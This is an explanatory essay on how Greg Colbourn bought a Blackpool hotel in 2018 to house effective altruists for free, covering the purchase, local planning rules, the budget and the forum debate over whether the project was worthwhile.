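# The founding of the EA Hotel in Blackpool by Greg Colbourn in 2018

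## How Colbourn came to buy a hotel in Blackpool

The EA Hotel opened in 2018 in Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England, as a place where people working on effective altruist projects could live and eat free for up to two years. Greg Colbourn, who had run a 3D-printing business, bought the building, then called the Athena Hotel, that spring with gains from ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. He promised to pay for the first year himself. A charity, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), later took over the project.

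### Expensive hubs and a plan nobody carried out

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. In 2018, Colbourn described it to The Times as "working out how to do the most good and then doing it". The causes he listed were global poverty and health, the treatment of animals, the far future (including the danger of runaway artificial intelligence), mental health, and the growth of the movement itself. Nuño Sempere, one of the hotel's guests, reposted the article as *EA Hotel (of which I was a guest) mentioned in The Times*.

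Much of the work in effective altruism is desk work, such as reading, research, writing, software and the paperwork of a new charity, and people can do most of it anywhere with an internet connection. In practice they gathered in a few cities, above all London, Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, because the organisations and donors were there. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) developed in Oxford and for a while managed group houses for its workers and volunteers. Someone with an early project idea needed to meet people who could advise on it, fund it or vouch for it to a funder, and those meetings happened in these cities.

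High rents limited what people without savings could work on. They either took paid work on the side or chose safe projects that would show results before the money ran out. *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years* (2018), Colbourn's announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site, put the cost of living frugally in London at about £15,000 a year. For the Bay Area, a reader who replied gave the hypothetical example of a team of three living on a $150,000 grant for six months. That figure was not based on a survey, but it gives a rough idea of the cost.

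Others had made the same calculation before Colbourn. By 2017 members of the movement, and of the neighbouring rationalist community (people interested in clearer reasoning, many of whom met through the website LessWrong), had several times proposed moving somewhere very cheap together, so that they could cut their living costs without losing their friends and collaborators. One commenter on the announcement recalled that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, had advocated something similar a few years earlier, and somebody had already researched cheap locations. These proposals had led to a few group houses but no cheap hub. A group around Geneva had a much larger plan, for a complex housing more than a hundred people working on threats to humanity's survival, but decided that the evidence did not justify putting resources into it.

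Colbourn thought these plans stalled because it was hard to get people to actually move. One person might be waiting to hear about a job, another might have a course or contract to finish, and a third might have a partner who would rather stay. Each move is also worth making only if the others move too, so a plan that needs twenty people in the same season can collapse when four or five hesitate. Buying a building first meant that one person took the financial risk and guests could then come one at a time, whenever it suited them. Colbourn acknowledged that having a building would not by itself make people come.

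### Colbourn and the sources of the idea

Colbourn was 37 when The Times interviewed him. He had a PhD and said he had procrastinated through most of it. While procrastinating, he read LessWrong and early effective altruist writing, and looked into 3D printing and open-source hardware, which later became his business. He had "mixed feelings" about people slacking off at the hotel because his own unsupervised time had proved useful. That experience partly explains why he wanted so few rules, though one career is weak evidence for such a policy.

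Colbourn opens the announcement by asking whether the reader longs to be free of material needs, and says that he himself had several times lost time to "unimportant and menial jobs" in order to get by. He considered this especially wasteful in a movement that he thought was short of good direct work in many of its causes.

A more recent influence was the first AI Safety Camp, a ten-day event in Gran Canaria where participants researched how to make artificial intelligence safe. Colbourn attended and saw some overlap between the participants and the people who might want to live in his hotel. The participants were very diligent, which raised his expectations of how conscientious his guests would be. He cautioned that everyone at the camp had to present their work on the last day, and his hotel would have no such deadline.

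Colbourn named three sources for the idea of a hotel. John Beshir had researched hotels as places for communal living, which made Colbourn receptive to the idea. Colbourn then searched a wide area on a popular property website, sorting by lowest price, and found that small hotels in Blackpool were among the cheapest buildings per bedroom. He had also been reading about the Chelsea Hotel in New York, where artists and writers lived for long periods and many did not pay their rent. Some gave the hotel paintings that later became very valuable. Colbourn credited the Chelsea with "billions of dollars worth of art" but gave no source for the figure. He wanted to copy its cheap rooms and lack of formal structure, and hoped that a few residents would do something remarkable enough to justify the rest.

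### The purchase

Colbourn paid for the hotel with money from the cryptocurrency boom of 2017. He had made large gains by the end of that year, though he mentioned more than one losing trade of around £50,000 as well as much larger winning ones. He sold ether to buy the hotel, and wrote that he could have had double the money if he had waited three weeks. The announcement doesn't say when he sold the ether.

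Colbourn took possession on 14 May 2018 and spent the following weeks ordering supplies and fitting new appliances and LED lighting. The agents had advertised eighteen bedrooms, but the room numbers skipped thirteen and there were only seventeen. Old subsidence had left the stairs and some of the floors leaning by about five degrees, which he compared to being on a ship. He told a commenter that the previous owners had retired, not gone out of business, and that for some time before retiring they had been content to take only their old regulars.

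Colbourn, writing three weeks after he got the keys, said the hotel cost £130,000, while The Times reported £100,000. His figure is much better supported, partly because he was the buyer and partly because other sums in his announcement depend on it. He assumed that a landlord would want a yearly return of 7 per cent on the price. On £130,000 that is £9,100 a year, or just under £45 a month for each of the seventeen rooms, which matches the monthly rent of £45 per person he quotes. He also put the price at £7,500 a room and estimated that a 15 per cent loss on resale would be £20,000. At £100,000, the rent would be about £34, the price per room under £6,000 and the loss £15,000. The Times gives no breakdown, and its figure may be a loose rounding or a mistake.

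The charity's records do not establish what Colbourn paid for the hotel. The Charity Commission's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, an entry in the official register for England and Wales, dates the charity's registration to 3 June 2020, so it did not yet exist when Colbourn bought the hotel. He bought it himself, intending to give it to a charity once he had set one up. CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2022/23* (2023) values its buildings at £135,000 on 31 October 2023, before Colbourn donated the house next door. The balance sheet also lists the same £135,000 as a revaluation reserve, so the figure is an estimate of the building's worth rather than a record of its purchase price. It is consistent with a price of £130,000 five years earlier but does not prove it. The building's entry at HM Land Registry would settle the question.

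Either figure is startlingly low compared with prices in the south of England. One reader of the announcement calculated that the seventeen-room hotel had cost a third as much as a two-bedroom flat in London.

### Why hotels in Blackpool were cheap

According to people at the hotel, Blackpool was a popular resort into the 1980s but lost customers when foreign holidays became cheap. They said the council then refused many owners permission to turn their hotels into housing, to protect the town's main source of income. These owners could sell only to the few people who wanted a hotel.

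*Blackpool*, a case study by the Local Government Association, which represents councils, confirms that visitor numbers had declined, but reports that the town reversed its fortunes from 2014 onwards through sustained public and private investment. It puts the number of visitors at 18 million a year and their spending at £1.5 billion. So Colbourn bought a hotel in a resort that still drew many tourists. A couple of weeks into his first season, he noticed that the streets outside were noisier with holidaymakers.

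A surplus of rooms kept prices down. Blackpool Council's planning policy page, *Holiday accommodation*, acknowledges that even after the upturn the town has too many bed spaces and that many of the businesses operate "at marginal levels". The council has a resort to promote, so it has little reason to exaggerate the surplus. The version told at the hotel goes further, with most of the old hotels completely vacant. Colbourn's description of his surroundings is closer to the council's. He described bed and breakfasts everywhere within fifty metres, with low prices and a great deal of spare capacity.

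The limits on conversion were also real, though looser than the story suggests. The council wanted the number of holiday beds to fall to a level the trade could support, and its main planning policy let more hotels and guest houses become homes than before. It kept restrictions in Holiday Accommodation Areas, the strongest clusters of hotels. It defined these areas in a planning document adopted in November 2017, six months before Colbourn took possession. Owners outside them could convert, but since 2011 they had had to take account of design guidance meant to ensure good-quality homes, and building to that standard costs money.

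The effect on the Athena's price depends on whether York Street, where it stands, is in one of the restricted areas. Colbourn evidently believed that some restriction applied, since he wrote that the zoning rules meant the building would remain "nominally" a hotel open to the public, with high prices and a "No Vacancies" sign in the front window. If he was right, the rules made the Athena harder to sell and held down its price, but hardly hindered him. He didn't want to turn it into flats, because he was looking for a building with many bedrooms, a large kitchen and common rooms.

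### The case for the town and for a hotel

Price was the first of Colbourn's reasons. He thought property in declining northern towns was perhaps more than ten times cheaper than in London. He estimated that living costs in Manchester were about double those in Blackpool, and that those in London were about double those in Manchester. Low costs also strengthened the charitable case for the hotel. A donor who pays for a guest's rent and food could instead give the money to an established charity, so the less those cost, the less the guest has to achieve for supporting them to be the better choice. Colbourn conceded that at London prices, a guest would have to be about as productive as someone already employed at a highly effective charity.

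Parts of South-East Asia were as cheap as Blackpool and had a better climate. Colbourn knew a few effective altruists who already lived there, agreed that a donor would get similar value from supporting them, and said that to be consistent he ought to offer them grants as well. He stayed in Britain partly because it was a rich English-speaking country with stable institutions, which he found fairly easy to deal with. He also had strong personal ties to the UK and, as founder and funder, wanted the project nearby. These personal reasons probably decided it, since nothing in his comparison shows that Blackpool was cheaper than Asia.

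Manchester was the obvious compromise. It was an hour from Blackpool by car and an hour and a half by train, and it had a newly active effective altruism group. Colbourn had moved there with housemates in 2017 because there was so much going on, but they rarely left the house. He used to say they "might as well have been in Blackpool". One household's habits don't tell us much about other people's, but the anecdote shows that he had in mind people who would work indoors most of the day wherever they lived, and for whom ten or twenty housemates would be enough company. He kept Manchester in mind for a second hotel if the first proved popular.

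For people like that, he saw the lack of distraction as an advantage. The beach was two minutes' walk away, wide and mostly empty out of season, and he thought long horizons were good for thinking. He also expected the unglamorous location to keep demand low. He needed few applicants so that he could fairly accept people without the detailed proposals that other funders required. Finally, he argued that having more effective altruists in northern England would mean fewer of them concentrated in London and the South-East if disaster struck there, and that the hotel's cellars could serve as a modest nuclear shelter.

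Other kinds of cheap building were also available in Blackpool. Colbourn estimated that people could live in a large shared house for up to 35 per cent less than in a hotel, because staff accounted for that share of the hotel's running costs. But residents would have to shop, cook and clean for themselves, and he estimated that a hotel's services would save each guest one to two hours a day. Housemates could in theory share the chores efficiently, but he had lived in several shared houses and had never seen it happen, whatever people intended at the start.

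Converted warehouses looked even cheaper, at perhaps £3,000 a room against £7,500 for a hotel, provided the planners agreed. At the same 7 per cent return, the yearly rent would be £210 for a warehouse room and £525 for a hotel room. The £315 difference was small compared with the budget of about £5,700 a year for each guest, most of which was for food and wages. A hotel also had private bedrooms around large common rooms, so people could work alone and still run into one another at meals. Colbourn connected this with the "hub-and-spoke" layout that the writer Cal Newport recommends for concentrated work.

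Colbourn was frank about Blackpool's drawbacks. He said it could be "fairly dull" for most of the year and had antisocial behaviour and petty crime. His answer to the crime was rather thin. He suggested that guests stick together when out at night and said, without quoting figures, that the statistics were no worse than those for Manchester, where he had been fine so far. Visas were a harder problem, because many of the people interested came from abroad. Those from outside the European Union already faced restrictions, and Brexit threatened to extend these to EU citizens. Colbourn hoped that his planned charity could sponsor guests for charity-worker visas of up to twelve months. The charity would first have to be set up and then apply to become a sponsor, and it did not join the register until the hotel had been open for two years.

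## The offer and the budget announced in June 2018

Colbourn set out his terms on 4 June 2018 in *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*. Guests would get a room with a desk, vegan meals, cleaning and laundry for free, along with a small stipend, which he soon set at £30 a week. They could stay for up to two years, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when a major piece of work was almost finished. He chose two years to give people time to get deep into a project without planning their next move, while keeping them from becoming dependent on the hotel.

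The facilities would be basic, though about two thirds of the rooms had their own bathrooms. Breakfast and lunch would be a buffet, and someone would cook dinner. Anyone who wanted meat or dairy could buy it and heat it up. Partners could stay too, but if they weren't doing effective altruist work they would have to pay roughly what they cost, £10 to £15 a day.

In return, guests had to pledge "to work towards doing the most good that I can". Colbourn didn't require them to produce more than they cost. He considered asking for a one-page progress report every three months, and perhaps setting a three-month probation period, but didn't commit to either. A "work coordinator" might meet with guests who wanted more structure, though he preferred to keep the meetings voluntary. He accepted that the hotel would need a way to remove guests who achieved very little, but didn't design one. The clear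 grounds for ejecting a guest were severe conflict and abuse, and he planned to adapt a code of conduct from the movement's conferences.

### Who could come, and who would run the place

Colbourn expected some guests to teach themselves subjects such as economics, programming or artificial intelligence so that they could later work on one of the movement's causes. Others would do research, write, or start a software or research project without worrying about how long their money would last. Such a project could be a business if its founder meant to give away the earnings.

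An online poll found that stays of one to three months were most popular. Colbourn suspected that stays of one to two years would do more good, because someone who needed only a few weeks could probably have done the same work elsewhere. More than thirty people had expressed interest by the time of the announcement, and he wanted three to five times as many to be sure of filling the rooms.

Applicants would fill in a form or talk to Colbourn by video instead of writing a detailed proposal. At least four of the five trustees of a planned charity would have to approve any free stay of more than a month. The four would have to include the hotel manager and a representative of the guests, so either could turn an applicant down. The manager alone would decide on shorter stays, and Colbourn was acting as manager until he could hire one.

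The manager would live in the hotel and receive £20,000 a year plus free room and board. The job covered administration, accounts, shopping, cooking, cleaning, laundry, social events and morale. In the first months it also included repairs, safety certificates, a website, a booking system and the paperwork for the charity. Colbourn knew this was too much for one person. He planned to send out the bed linen at about £2 per guest a week, bring in cleaners at weekends, hire part-time staff and ask one or two guests to help with dinner. He estimated total staff costs at about £30,000, including roughly £10,000 for staff other than the manager.

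Four or five people had run the hotel when it was full in the 1980s. Colbourn argued that most of their work had been in the restaurant, and that buffets and a choice of two dinners would remove much of it. That is plausible for the kitchen, but unlike the old staff, the EA Hotel's staff were also expected to raise morale and advise guests on their careers.

### What each guest would cost

The notional rent of £45 a month was a small part of the cost per guest. With bills, food, wages and the stipend included, Colbourn calculated a cost of £5,700 a year for each of sixteen guests, who would have a bedroom each, with the manager in the seventeenth. That comes to £91,200 for the whole hotel. Elsewhere in the announcement, however, he gives the annual budget as £87,000 and the cost per guest as about £5,400.

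The difference comes from a late change to the stipend, which began at £25 a week. A reader listed things the budget left out, including medicines, razors, contact lenses and haircuts. Colbourn agreed, added money for pharmacy and miscellaneous spending, and raised the stipend to £30. The extra £5 a week adds £260 a year. Without it, a guest costs £5,440 a year instead of £5,700, and sixteen guests cost £87,040. He updated the main figure in July and evidently missed the other two.

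Colbourn also estimated that the cost would fall to about £4,000 each if people shared rooms and the hotel held 35. The total would then be £140,000, which is £48,800 more than for sixteen, or just under £2,570 for each of the nineteen extra people. Food at £2.75 a day (about £1,000 a year) and the £1,560 stipend account for almost all of that increase, so he was assuming that nineteen more guests would need hardly any more staff, heating or repairs, which is optimistic for a building with one kitchen and one full-time employee.

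Empty rooms would raise the cost per guest. Colbourn thought that running the hotel for six months at no more than half occupancy would cost less than £33,000. At that rate, hosting eight guests would cost up to £66,000 a year, or £8,250 each.

| Guests | Cost of the hotel per year | Cost per guest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | up to £66,000 | up to £8,250 |
| 16 | £91,200 | £5,700 |
| 35 | about £140,000 | about £4,000 |

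These figures include no depreciation on the building, because Colbourn expected it to keep its value. Actual costs in the first months were fairly close to the plan. *EA Hotel Fundraiser 1*, the hotel's first appeal for outside money, puts them at about £10,000 a month for some twenty residents, or £6,000 each a year. That was nearly a fifth more than the £5,100 or so per person that Colbourn's assumptions implied for twenty people.

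If too few people wanted to stay for free, paying guests could fill the other rooms. Colbourn put the cost of a guest, without the stipend, at £330 a month when all sixteen rooms were in use. If eight guests paid 50% more than that, £495, each would bring in £165 more than they cost, which would cover half the room and board of one of the eight staying for free. The other half would come to £1,980 a year, and the stipend would raise the yearly cost of each free guest to £3,540, which he rounded to £3,500.

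This example assumes that the paying rooms are never empty. With shorter stays and gaps between bookings, Colbourn thought the saving would be between 10 and 35 per cent. He also calculated that the eight paying guests could cover the whole cost of the other eight, including stipends, if they paid double the cost price plus £30 a week. He gives this price as £825 a month in one place and £780 in another, while his cost price of £330 a month gives £790. All three are within local room rates, which he put at £15 to £60 a night without food. He saw this arrangement as a possible model for hotels elsewhere, but in Blackpool he wanted as many free guests as possible and would give their rooms to paying guests only if money ran short.

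Colbourn also suggested raising money by charging outsiders £1 a day for the right to move in after a global catastrophe. When a reader objected that this would be hard to enforce and that first come, first served would be fairer, Colbourn said the reader was probably right.

### The argument that guests would be worth the money

Colbourn called the hotel a form of "hits-based giving", which means funding many uncertain projects and expecting a few large successes to make up for the rest. The phrase came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The standard illustration, from its *Hits-Based Giving*, compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, and the other has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 but otherwise achieves nothing. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so a donor who cares only about the average should value them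 equally.

To justify the cost, a guest had to do more good in a year than £5,700 would do if given to the most effective charities, such as those recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The guest also had to make up for the good he or she would otherwise have done. Colbourn thought this would usually be small, since people would come mainly when they had no better option. He suggested a couple of thousand pounds a year, roughly what someone would give by donating a tenth of a median salary.

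Together these mean the hotel would have to do as much good each year as a £123,000 donation to an outstanding charity, or about £7,700 for each of sixteen guests. Colbourn wrote that a single major success would justify the whole project. That success would have to match the full £123,000 if the other fifteen guests achieved nothing, or £770,000 if only one guest in a hundred achieved anything in a year. It isn't absurd to expect that much from someone who founds a good charity or does important research. But Colbourn didn't estimate how often such people would come to Blackpool or how many of them would have done the same work anyway, and the argument depends on both.

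He thought funders were too cautious about small projects. He argued that the right amount to put into a risky investment with a large possible gain is often "a small amount" rather than zero. He estimated that about a thousand people a year applied for grants within the movement. If each asked for $100,000, funding them all would cost $100 million, while Open Philanthropy had roughly $10 billion to spend. He therefore thought the movement could afford many more failures. To keep out scammers, he suggested, funders could ask for references and a history of involvement.

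Coefficient Giving's current guidance, which dates from after the hotel opened, is more demanding. The funder looks for strong track records, backs only grantees with clear goals, and warns that estimates of risky projects tend to be optimistic. Colbourn asked for less because he wanted to reach people who couldn't yet write a convincing application. At £5,700 per guest, each mistake would cost him far less than it would cost a funder making million-dollar grants, so he could make more of them. But without proposals, he lacked much of the information that might have helped him identify promising guests.

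The hotel later tried to put the argument into a formula. Toon Alfrink drafted *EA Hotel Fundraiser 3* (2019), which compares the value added by residents with the value added by the staff another organisation could hire for the same donation. Alfrink could estimate costs and working hours, but the comparison depended on the relative value of the residents' work. Alfrink found this almost impossible to estimate formally and asked donors to rely on their own intuition.

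### Rooms instead of grants

Colbourn also considered giving people the money instead. His main objection was that it would pay for less of their time in an expensive city. A frugal year in London cost £15,000, 2.6 times the £5,700 cost of a year at the hotel, so the same money would last less than five months there. Colbourn rounded this to a third of the time. He then added the benefit to guests of not having to cook, clean or do laundry, and concluded that a person in London would have to be about four times as productive as the average guest to be as good a use of his money.

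Colbourn's ratio of four is a little high. He expected guests to save one to two hours a day, or seven to fourteen hours a week. If they spent all of that time working, a 40-hour week would become 47 to 54 hours, and the ratio would rise from 2.6 to between 3.1 and 3.6. The ratio reaches four only if he starts from three and uses the upper estimate of the time saved.

When the hotel later surveyed its residents for *EA Hotel Fundraiser 3*, they reported an average of 40 productive hours a week and thought they would have managed 29 elsewhere. The gain of 11 hours falls within Colbourn's range and would put the ratio at about 3.6. But the residents were estimating their own productivity for an appeal that would pay for their rooms, so the true gain may well have been smaller.

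Occupancy affects the cost comparison more than chores do. With the hotel half empty and each guest costing up to £8,250, London was only about 1.8 times as expensive. The comparison also depends on an hour's work being equally valuable in both places, although contacts were one of the main reasons for paying to live in London.

### What failure would cost

Colbourn estimated that he would lose about £50,000 if the project failed, with up to £33,000 going on six months of running costs and perhaps £20,000 lost on the resale. He also counted 250 hours of his own time, as well as the time of staff and volunteers. He thought the possible gains were so much larger than these losses that he should go ahead even if the chance of failure was 50 per cent. He also expected to learn a good deal about whether cheap communal living could work for the movement.

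Colbourn acknowledged that £50,000 could pay for many other good projects and that the decision perhaps deserved more analysis, and he offered to fund anyone willing to build a quantitative model. But he also thought it was sometimes better to try something than to keep analysing it.

The estimate covers only a failure that becomes obvious quickly, with empty rooms and a sale after six months. If the hotel were full but its guests achieved little, the failure would be much harder to recognise. The hotel would cost £91,200 a year, and because Colbourn asked for so few reports, it might run for the full two years before anyone was sure it had failed. He also left out any damage to the movement's reputation, though that worried him when choosing a name.

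### The name

Colbourn's suggested names included "The EA Hotel", "The Bentham Hotel", after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, and "The Phoenix' Nest". He saw a risk in using "EA" in the name of a project that depended on risky cryptocurrency investments and might achieve nothing. Members of the project's Facebook group seemed to share his caution, as the existing name, Athena, was ahead of "The EA Hotel: Blackpool" in their poll. He considered keeping "Athena" and colouring its E and final A in the movement's turquoise. When a reader argued that the name should suit paying guests from outside the movement, he replied that it was fine to keep the name Athena.

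The building kept that name, but the project became known as the EA Hotel, and its website opened that August at eahotel.org. While applying for charitable status, the project renamed itself the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR). It explained that people associated hotels too closely with profit, and that it wanted to be immediately recognisable as a non-profit. A later forum thread, *What should CEEALAR be called*, reopened the question because people had complained about the new name, and "Athena" was again among the suggestions.

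### Trustees and money after the first year

Colbourn planned to give the building to a Charitable Incorporated Organisation (CIO), a legal form for charities in England and Wales. He chose the "foundation" type, in which the trustees are the only members. Giving the hotel away would spare him tax on the capital gains that had paid for it. The five trustees would be Colbourn, the manager, a representative of the guests and two people from outside. He had first thought of excluding anyone who lived or worked at the hotel from the board, to avoid conflicts of interest, but worried that the board would then lose touch with the hotel.

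A reader who had hosted effective altruists in London warned Colbourn that charity law restricts the benefits trustees may receive, which complicated having a non-paying guest and a salaried manager on the board. The Charity Commission registered the project as a foundation CIO in 2020. Its current entry on the Commission's register lists three trustees, with Colbourn as chair, and does not identify either of the others as a manager or guest representative.

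Colbourn had secured enough money for the first year. He expected to cover the next few years too, provided cryptocurrency markets kept at least a third of the value they had on the day of the announcement. In the longer term he wanted several donors, to make the hotel more stable and more accountable.

Guests were considering stays of up to two years, but the hotel had enough money for only one. Colbourn intended to give them a contractual right to food and a room, but the charity that would honour the contracts did not yet exist. He suggested that the hotel might start replacing free guests with paying ones if its reserves fell below twelve months of running costs. Unless his remaining cryptocurrency counted as a reserve, that would happen almost as soon as the hotel opened.

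## How the plan was received in 2018

Colbourn ended his announcement, *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*, by asking readers for strong reasons to think the hotel was a bad idea. Several gave reasons, but most simply congratulated him, and the post received about 100 points in readers' votes. One reader compared the hotel to Building 20 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where people from different fields worked side by side with celebrated results. The London host who had warned Colbourn about charity law was on the whole happy to have put people up, and offered to help find hotel guests a room in London for business trips. A third reader advised Colbourn to recruit through university groups, because students and new graduates have a lot of time, little money and few ties. Colbourn welcomed the idea because few people from the UK had shown interest by then.

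A commenter called vollmer didn't think the votes were strong evidence of the hotel's value. The post had received far more votes than one about Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme for starting new charities that he found similarly exciting. He suspected that people liked the idea of living among like-minded friends, but said the post might just have been shared more widely. Colbourn checked the share counter, which showed 174 Facebook shares, and found that the number went up when he clicked on it to see where the post had been shared.

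A community organiser from London offered another explanation for the votes. Employers and funders in the movement had turned many people down while telling them that talent was scarce and money wasn't, so these people were bound to like a funder with more relaxed standards. If so, the votes were decent evidence of demand for the hotel but weak evidence that it would do much good.

### Whether good projects already had funders

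vollmer set out the main case against the hotel on 6 June, two days after the announcement. He praised Colbourn for risking his own money, but thought that most people doing valuable work couldn't use the hotel. Students had to be near their universities. Anyone launching a great project could very likely find a donor within the movement, and that donor should be glad to pay for a big city. Outside the Bay Area, he argued, rent was rarely what held a project back. The hotel might therefore fill up with people whose work donors had decided not to fund, especially if no highly experienced effective altruists were there to lead it.

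John Maxwell, whom Colbourn had credited with several ideas in the announcement, replied that EA Grants, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s scheme for funding individuals and small projects, had rejected 95 per cent of its applications. Another commenter, who was about to move to Blackpool, put the number of funded projects at 33 out of 722, or 4.6 per cent, and doubted that CEA could reliably pick the best 33 from a list that long, since even experienced investors miss winners.

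vollmer guessed that perhaps half of the applicants barely knew the movement. Leaving them out, EA Grants still funded only 33 of 361, about 9 per cent. He also thought CEA might accept 20 to 30 per cent in the next round. In a round of 722 that would be 144 to 217 projects, at least 110 more than the scheme had funded. So on his own guesses, there were enough fundable projects without money to fill the hotel several times over. But he had a good reply, which was that funders could simply give money to the best of the rejected projects. Few of those people could move to Blackpool, and a hotel room is much less flexible than a grant.

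Some people never get as far as applying for funding. The organiser from London argued that people without savings can't take time off to earn the trust of those who might vouch for them, develop a proposal, change careers or recover from burnout, and that the hotel would give them that time. The organiser had turned down money from three close friends for fear that it might harm the friendships, and would have been embarrassed to move back in with parents but proud to move into the hotel. The hotel's first long-term resident, who was studying machine learning independently, had never applied for funding anywhere and didn't expect anyone to give a grant for it. *The Case for The EA Hotel*, an essay from the later debate over funding the hotel, makes a similar argument about a missing step between talented people and good projects.

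The resident also thought that Vollmer's reasoning ruled out too much. As funders pick the projects they like, more and more of the remaining projects have already been rejected by somebody, so if rejection is a reason not to fund a project, each new funder has a reason to fund nothing. Effective altruists often give the opposite advice, to look for good projects that nobody else will support. I expect both considerations matter, and rejection by a scheme that turns down 95 per cent of applicants is fairly weak evidence against a project.

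Colbourn accepted that the average quality of the work might be lower, but replied that the hotel's low costs could still let it do as much good per pound. His reply addresses projects that achieve little, but not projects that do harm.

### Harmful projects and the unilateralist's curse

vollmer's worry about harm was that the first bad project in an area can do more damage than one more good project can make up for. His example was that the first political protest for regulating artificial intelligence might do more harm than a thoughtful policy project could prevent. Colbourn could think of only one bad project in the movement's history, and it didn't seem to have caused much lasting damage. He pointed out that venture capitalists expect most of the start-ups they fund to fail, and wondered why charitable funders were so much more cautious.

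vollmer thought there had been more than one, and that some projects of the Effective Altruism Foundation had probably done harm too. He added that venture capitalists care about their own profit. They can lose only what they put in, so they have no financial reason to count damage to anyone else. A charitable funder does have to count it, and I think this answers Colbourn's comparison.

One commenter proposed barring guests from policy, publicity and political work because such work is irreversible and hard to evaluate. The commenter also doubted that Colbourn or a manager could screen out bad projects by interviewing people. Another objected that the rule has no clear boundary, since even a £10 donation to a malaria charity is irreversible. Both sides thought research was safer, except for research that produces information dangerous in the wrong hands.

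The commenter who was moving to Blackpool went further and argued that a project probably does more good than harm if some effective altruist thinks it is a good idea. The London organiser replied that this overlooked the unilateralist's curse, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, described in a 2016 paper. The curse arises when several people can each take an action alone that affects everybody. Each person estimates the action's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The action therefore happens whenever the most optimistic person approves, even if everyone else thinks it harmful.

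Suppose a project is harmful and each person considering it has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. If only one person can launch it, the chance that it goes ahead is 10 per cent. If five people can, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With twenty people it is 88 per cent. Random error is therefore enough to produce the curse, even if nobody is reckless. The organiser, who admitted not having read the paper, thought the curse depended on people underestimating the harm their projects might do. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position share their evidence, or give weight to what the others would decide, before acting alone.

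*EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years* drew a long exchange between the organiser and a commenter about whether the unilateralist's curse applied to the hotel. The organiser thought that guests had too little power for the curse to matter much and expected the hotel to do more good than harm, but worried that it might attract exactly the projects that a central funder had already screened out. The commenter answered that large funders can act alone too, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant to the AI company OpenAI as an example of a possibly harmful grant. The commenter had once proposed a league of donors to deal with the problem, but few people were keen.

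By the end, their views were closer than they had seemed. The organiser believed most people's ideas for improving the world are bad, but people should usually test them anyway because others can step in when an idea starts to go wrong. The exceptions were high-stakes actions that a few people can take without anyone else's agreement, such as ones that risk the movement's reputation or spread dangerous information.

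I think that is about right. Someone studying programming on £30 a week can't do much damage. But a guest needs no money to publish something dangerous or embarrass the movement in public, and the curse does apply to that kind of work. Colbourn's plan to have at least four of five trustees approve any long free stay would have helped, since one enthusiast couldn't admit a guest alone. But the trustees would approve only the stay, and guests could change their projects after they arrived.

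### Cheap living against a good location

vollmer also argued that living in a major hub could add more to a project's value than Blackpool would save. He would rather get $100,000 worth of good for $25,000 than $50,000 worth for $4,000, because he thought the movement was shorter of talented people than of money. If there is only one person to place, the hub is the better choice, with a gain of $75,000 after costs against $46,000. But the $25,000 could also support six people in Blackpool, who would together do $300,000 worth of good. The answer depends on whether people or money is scarcer. If Colbourn was right that talented people were losing time to menial jobs, at least some of the shortage of talent was really money failing to reach people.

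Both sides chose favourable numbers. vollmer assumed that moving to a hub would double a person's impact. He pointed to start-ups and programmers, who often gain more from moving to the Bay Area than they pay in extra living costs, but that evidence applies better to selling software than to writing a literature review. On the other side, the commenter who imagined a team of three spending $150,000 in six months in the Bay Area claimed that $50,000 would keep six people in Blackpool for three years, making the money go 36 times as far. At Colbourn's £5,700 a year, then about $7,300, those eighteen years of work would cost about $131,000, so the money would go nearly fourteen times as far. The advantage would be smaller compared with anyone living frugally.

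The argument continued in August, when Scott Alexander (2018) introduced the hotel on his widely read blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Practically-a-book review*. One reader argued that high rents give effective altruists a strong incentive to leave expensive cities, so those who stay are probably getting something in return. Another pointed out that the train from Blackpool takes less than three hours to London and about three and a half to Oxford. A third replied that any meeting would then take up a day or two, so guests would attend them only occasionally.

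The most promising answer was that guests would bring some of the benefits of a hub with them. One sceptical reader thought that cheap rent and good internet wouldn't persuade anyone to move, but that sixteen committed colleagues in the same building might. Maxwell, by then a resident, reported that so many people passed through that he saw more of other effective altruists than he had in the Bay Area. His report counts against the idea that guests would be isolated, though he had a stake in the project, and company isn't the same as access to funders and senior researchers.

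### Finding a manager

Gregory Lewis was glad that Colbourn was trying the idea instead of just debating it online. His more immediate worry was that the project depended on a good manager and the job looked unattractive. The job required operations skills that the movement was already short of, the work would be hard, and the manager would get fewer of the benefits than the guests. Lewis estimated that the £20,000 salary was just over half what similar private-sector jobs paid.

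Colbourn replied that £20,000 was not bad for Blackpool and that the manager would also get free room and board and the company of the guests. Room and board, at his own cost price of £330 a month, would add about £4,000 a year. If Lewis was right about private-sector pay, the total was still roughly £15,000 below it. Colbourn later changed the advertisement to say that the salary was negotiable.

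Other commenters doubted that one person could do the manager's job. One had organised a weekend retreat for 25 people, found the housing, cooking and cleaning very hard, and made significant mistakes. This commenter thought they were better at running a household than most of the effective altruists they met in London. Colbourn thought that a friendly, reasonably skilled generalist who cared about the project could manage, and that the hotel would fill slowly enough for the manager to learn. He also planned to buy most supplies in bulk every six to eight weeks and had budgeted for a part-time weekend manager.

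Several people urged Colbourn to look outside the movement. One suggested recruiting an existing hotel manager in Blackpool and leaving the mentoring to an outgoing guest. Another noted that he wanted an excellent cook who could also keep the building clean, pay the bills and stay within the law, but was searching among only a couple of thousand people worldwide. Colbourn feared that an outsider would be motivated mainly by pay, leaving volunteer trustees to direct the project in their spare time. He was willing to split the role only as a fallback.

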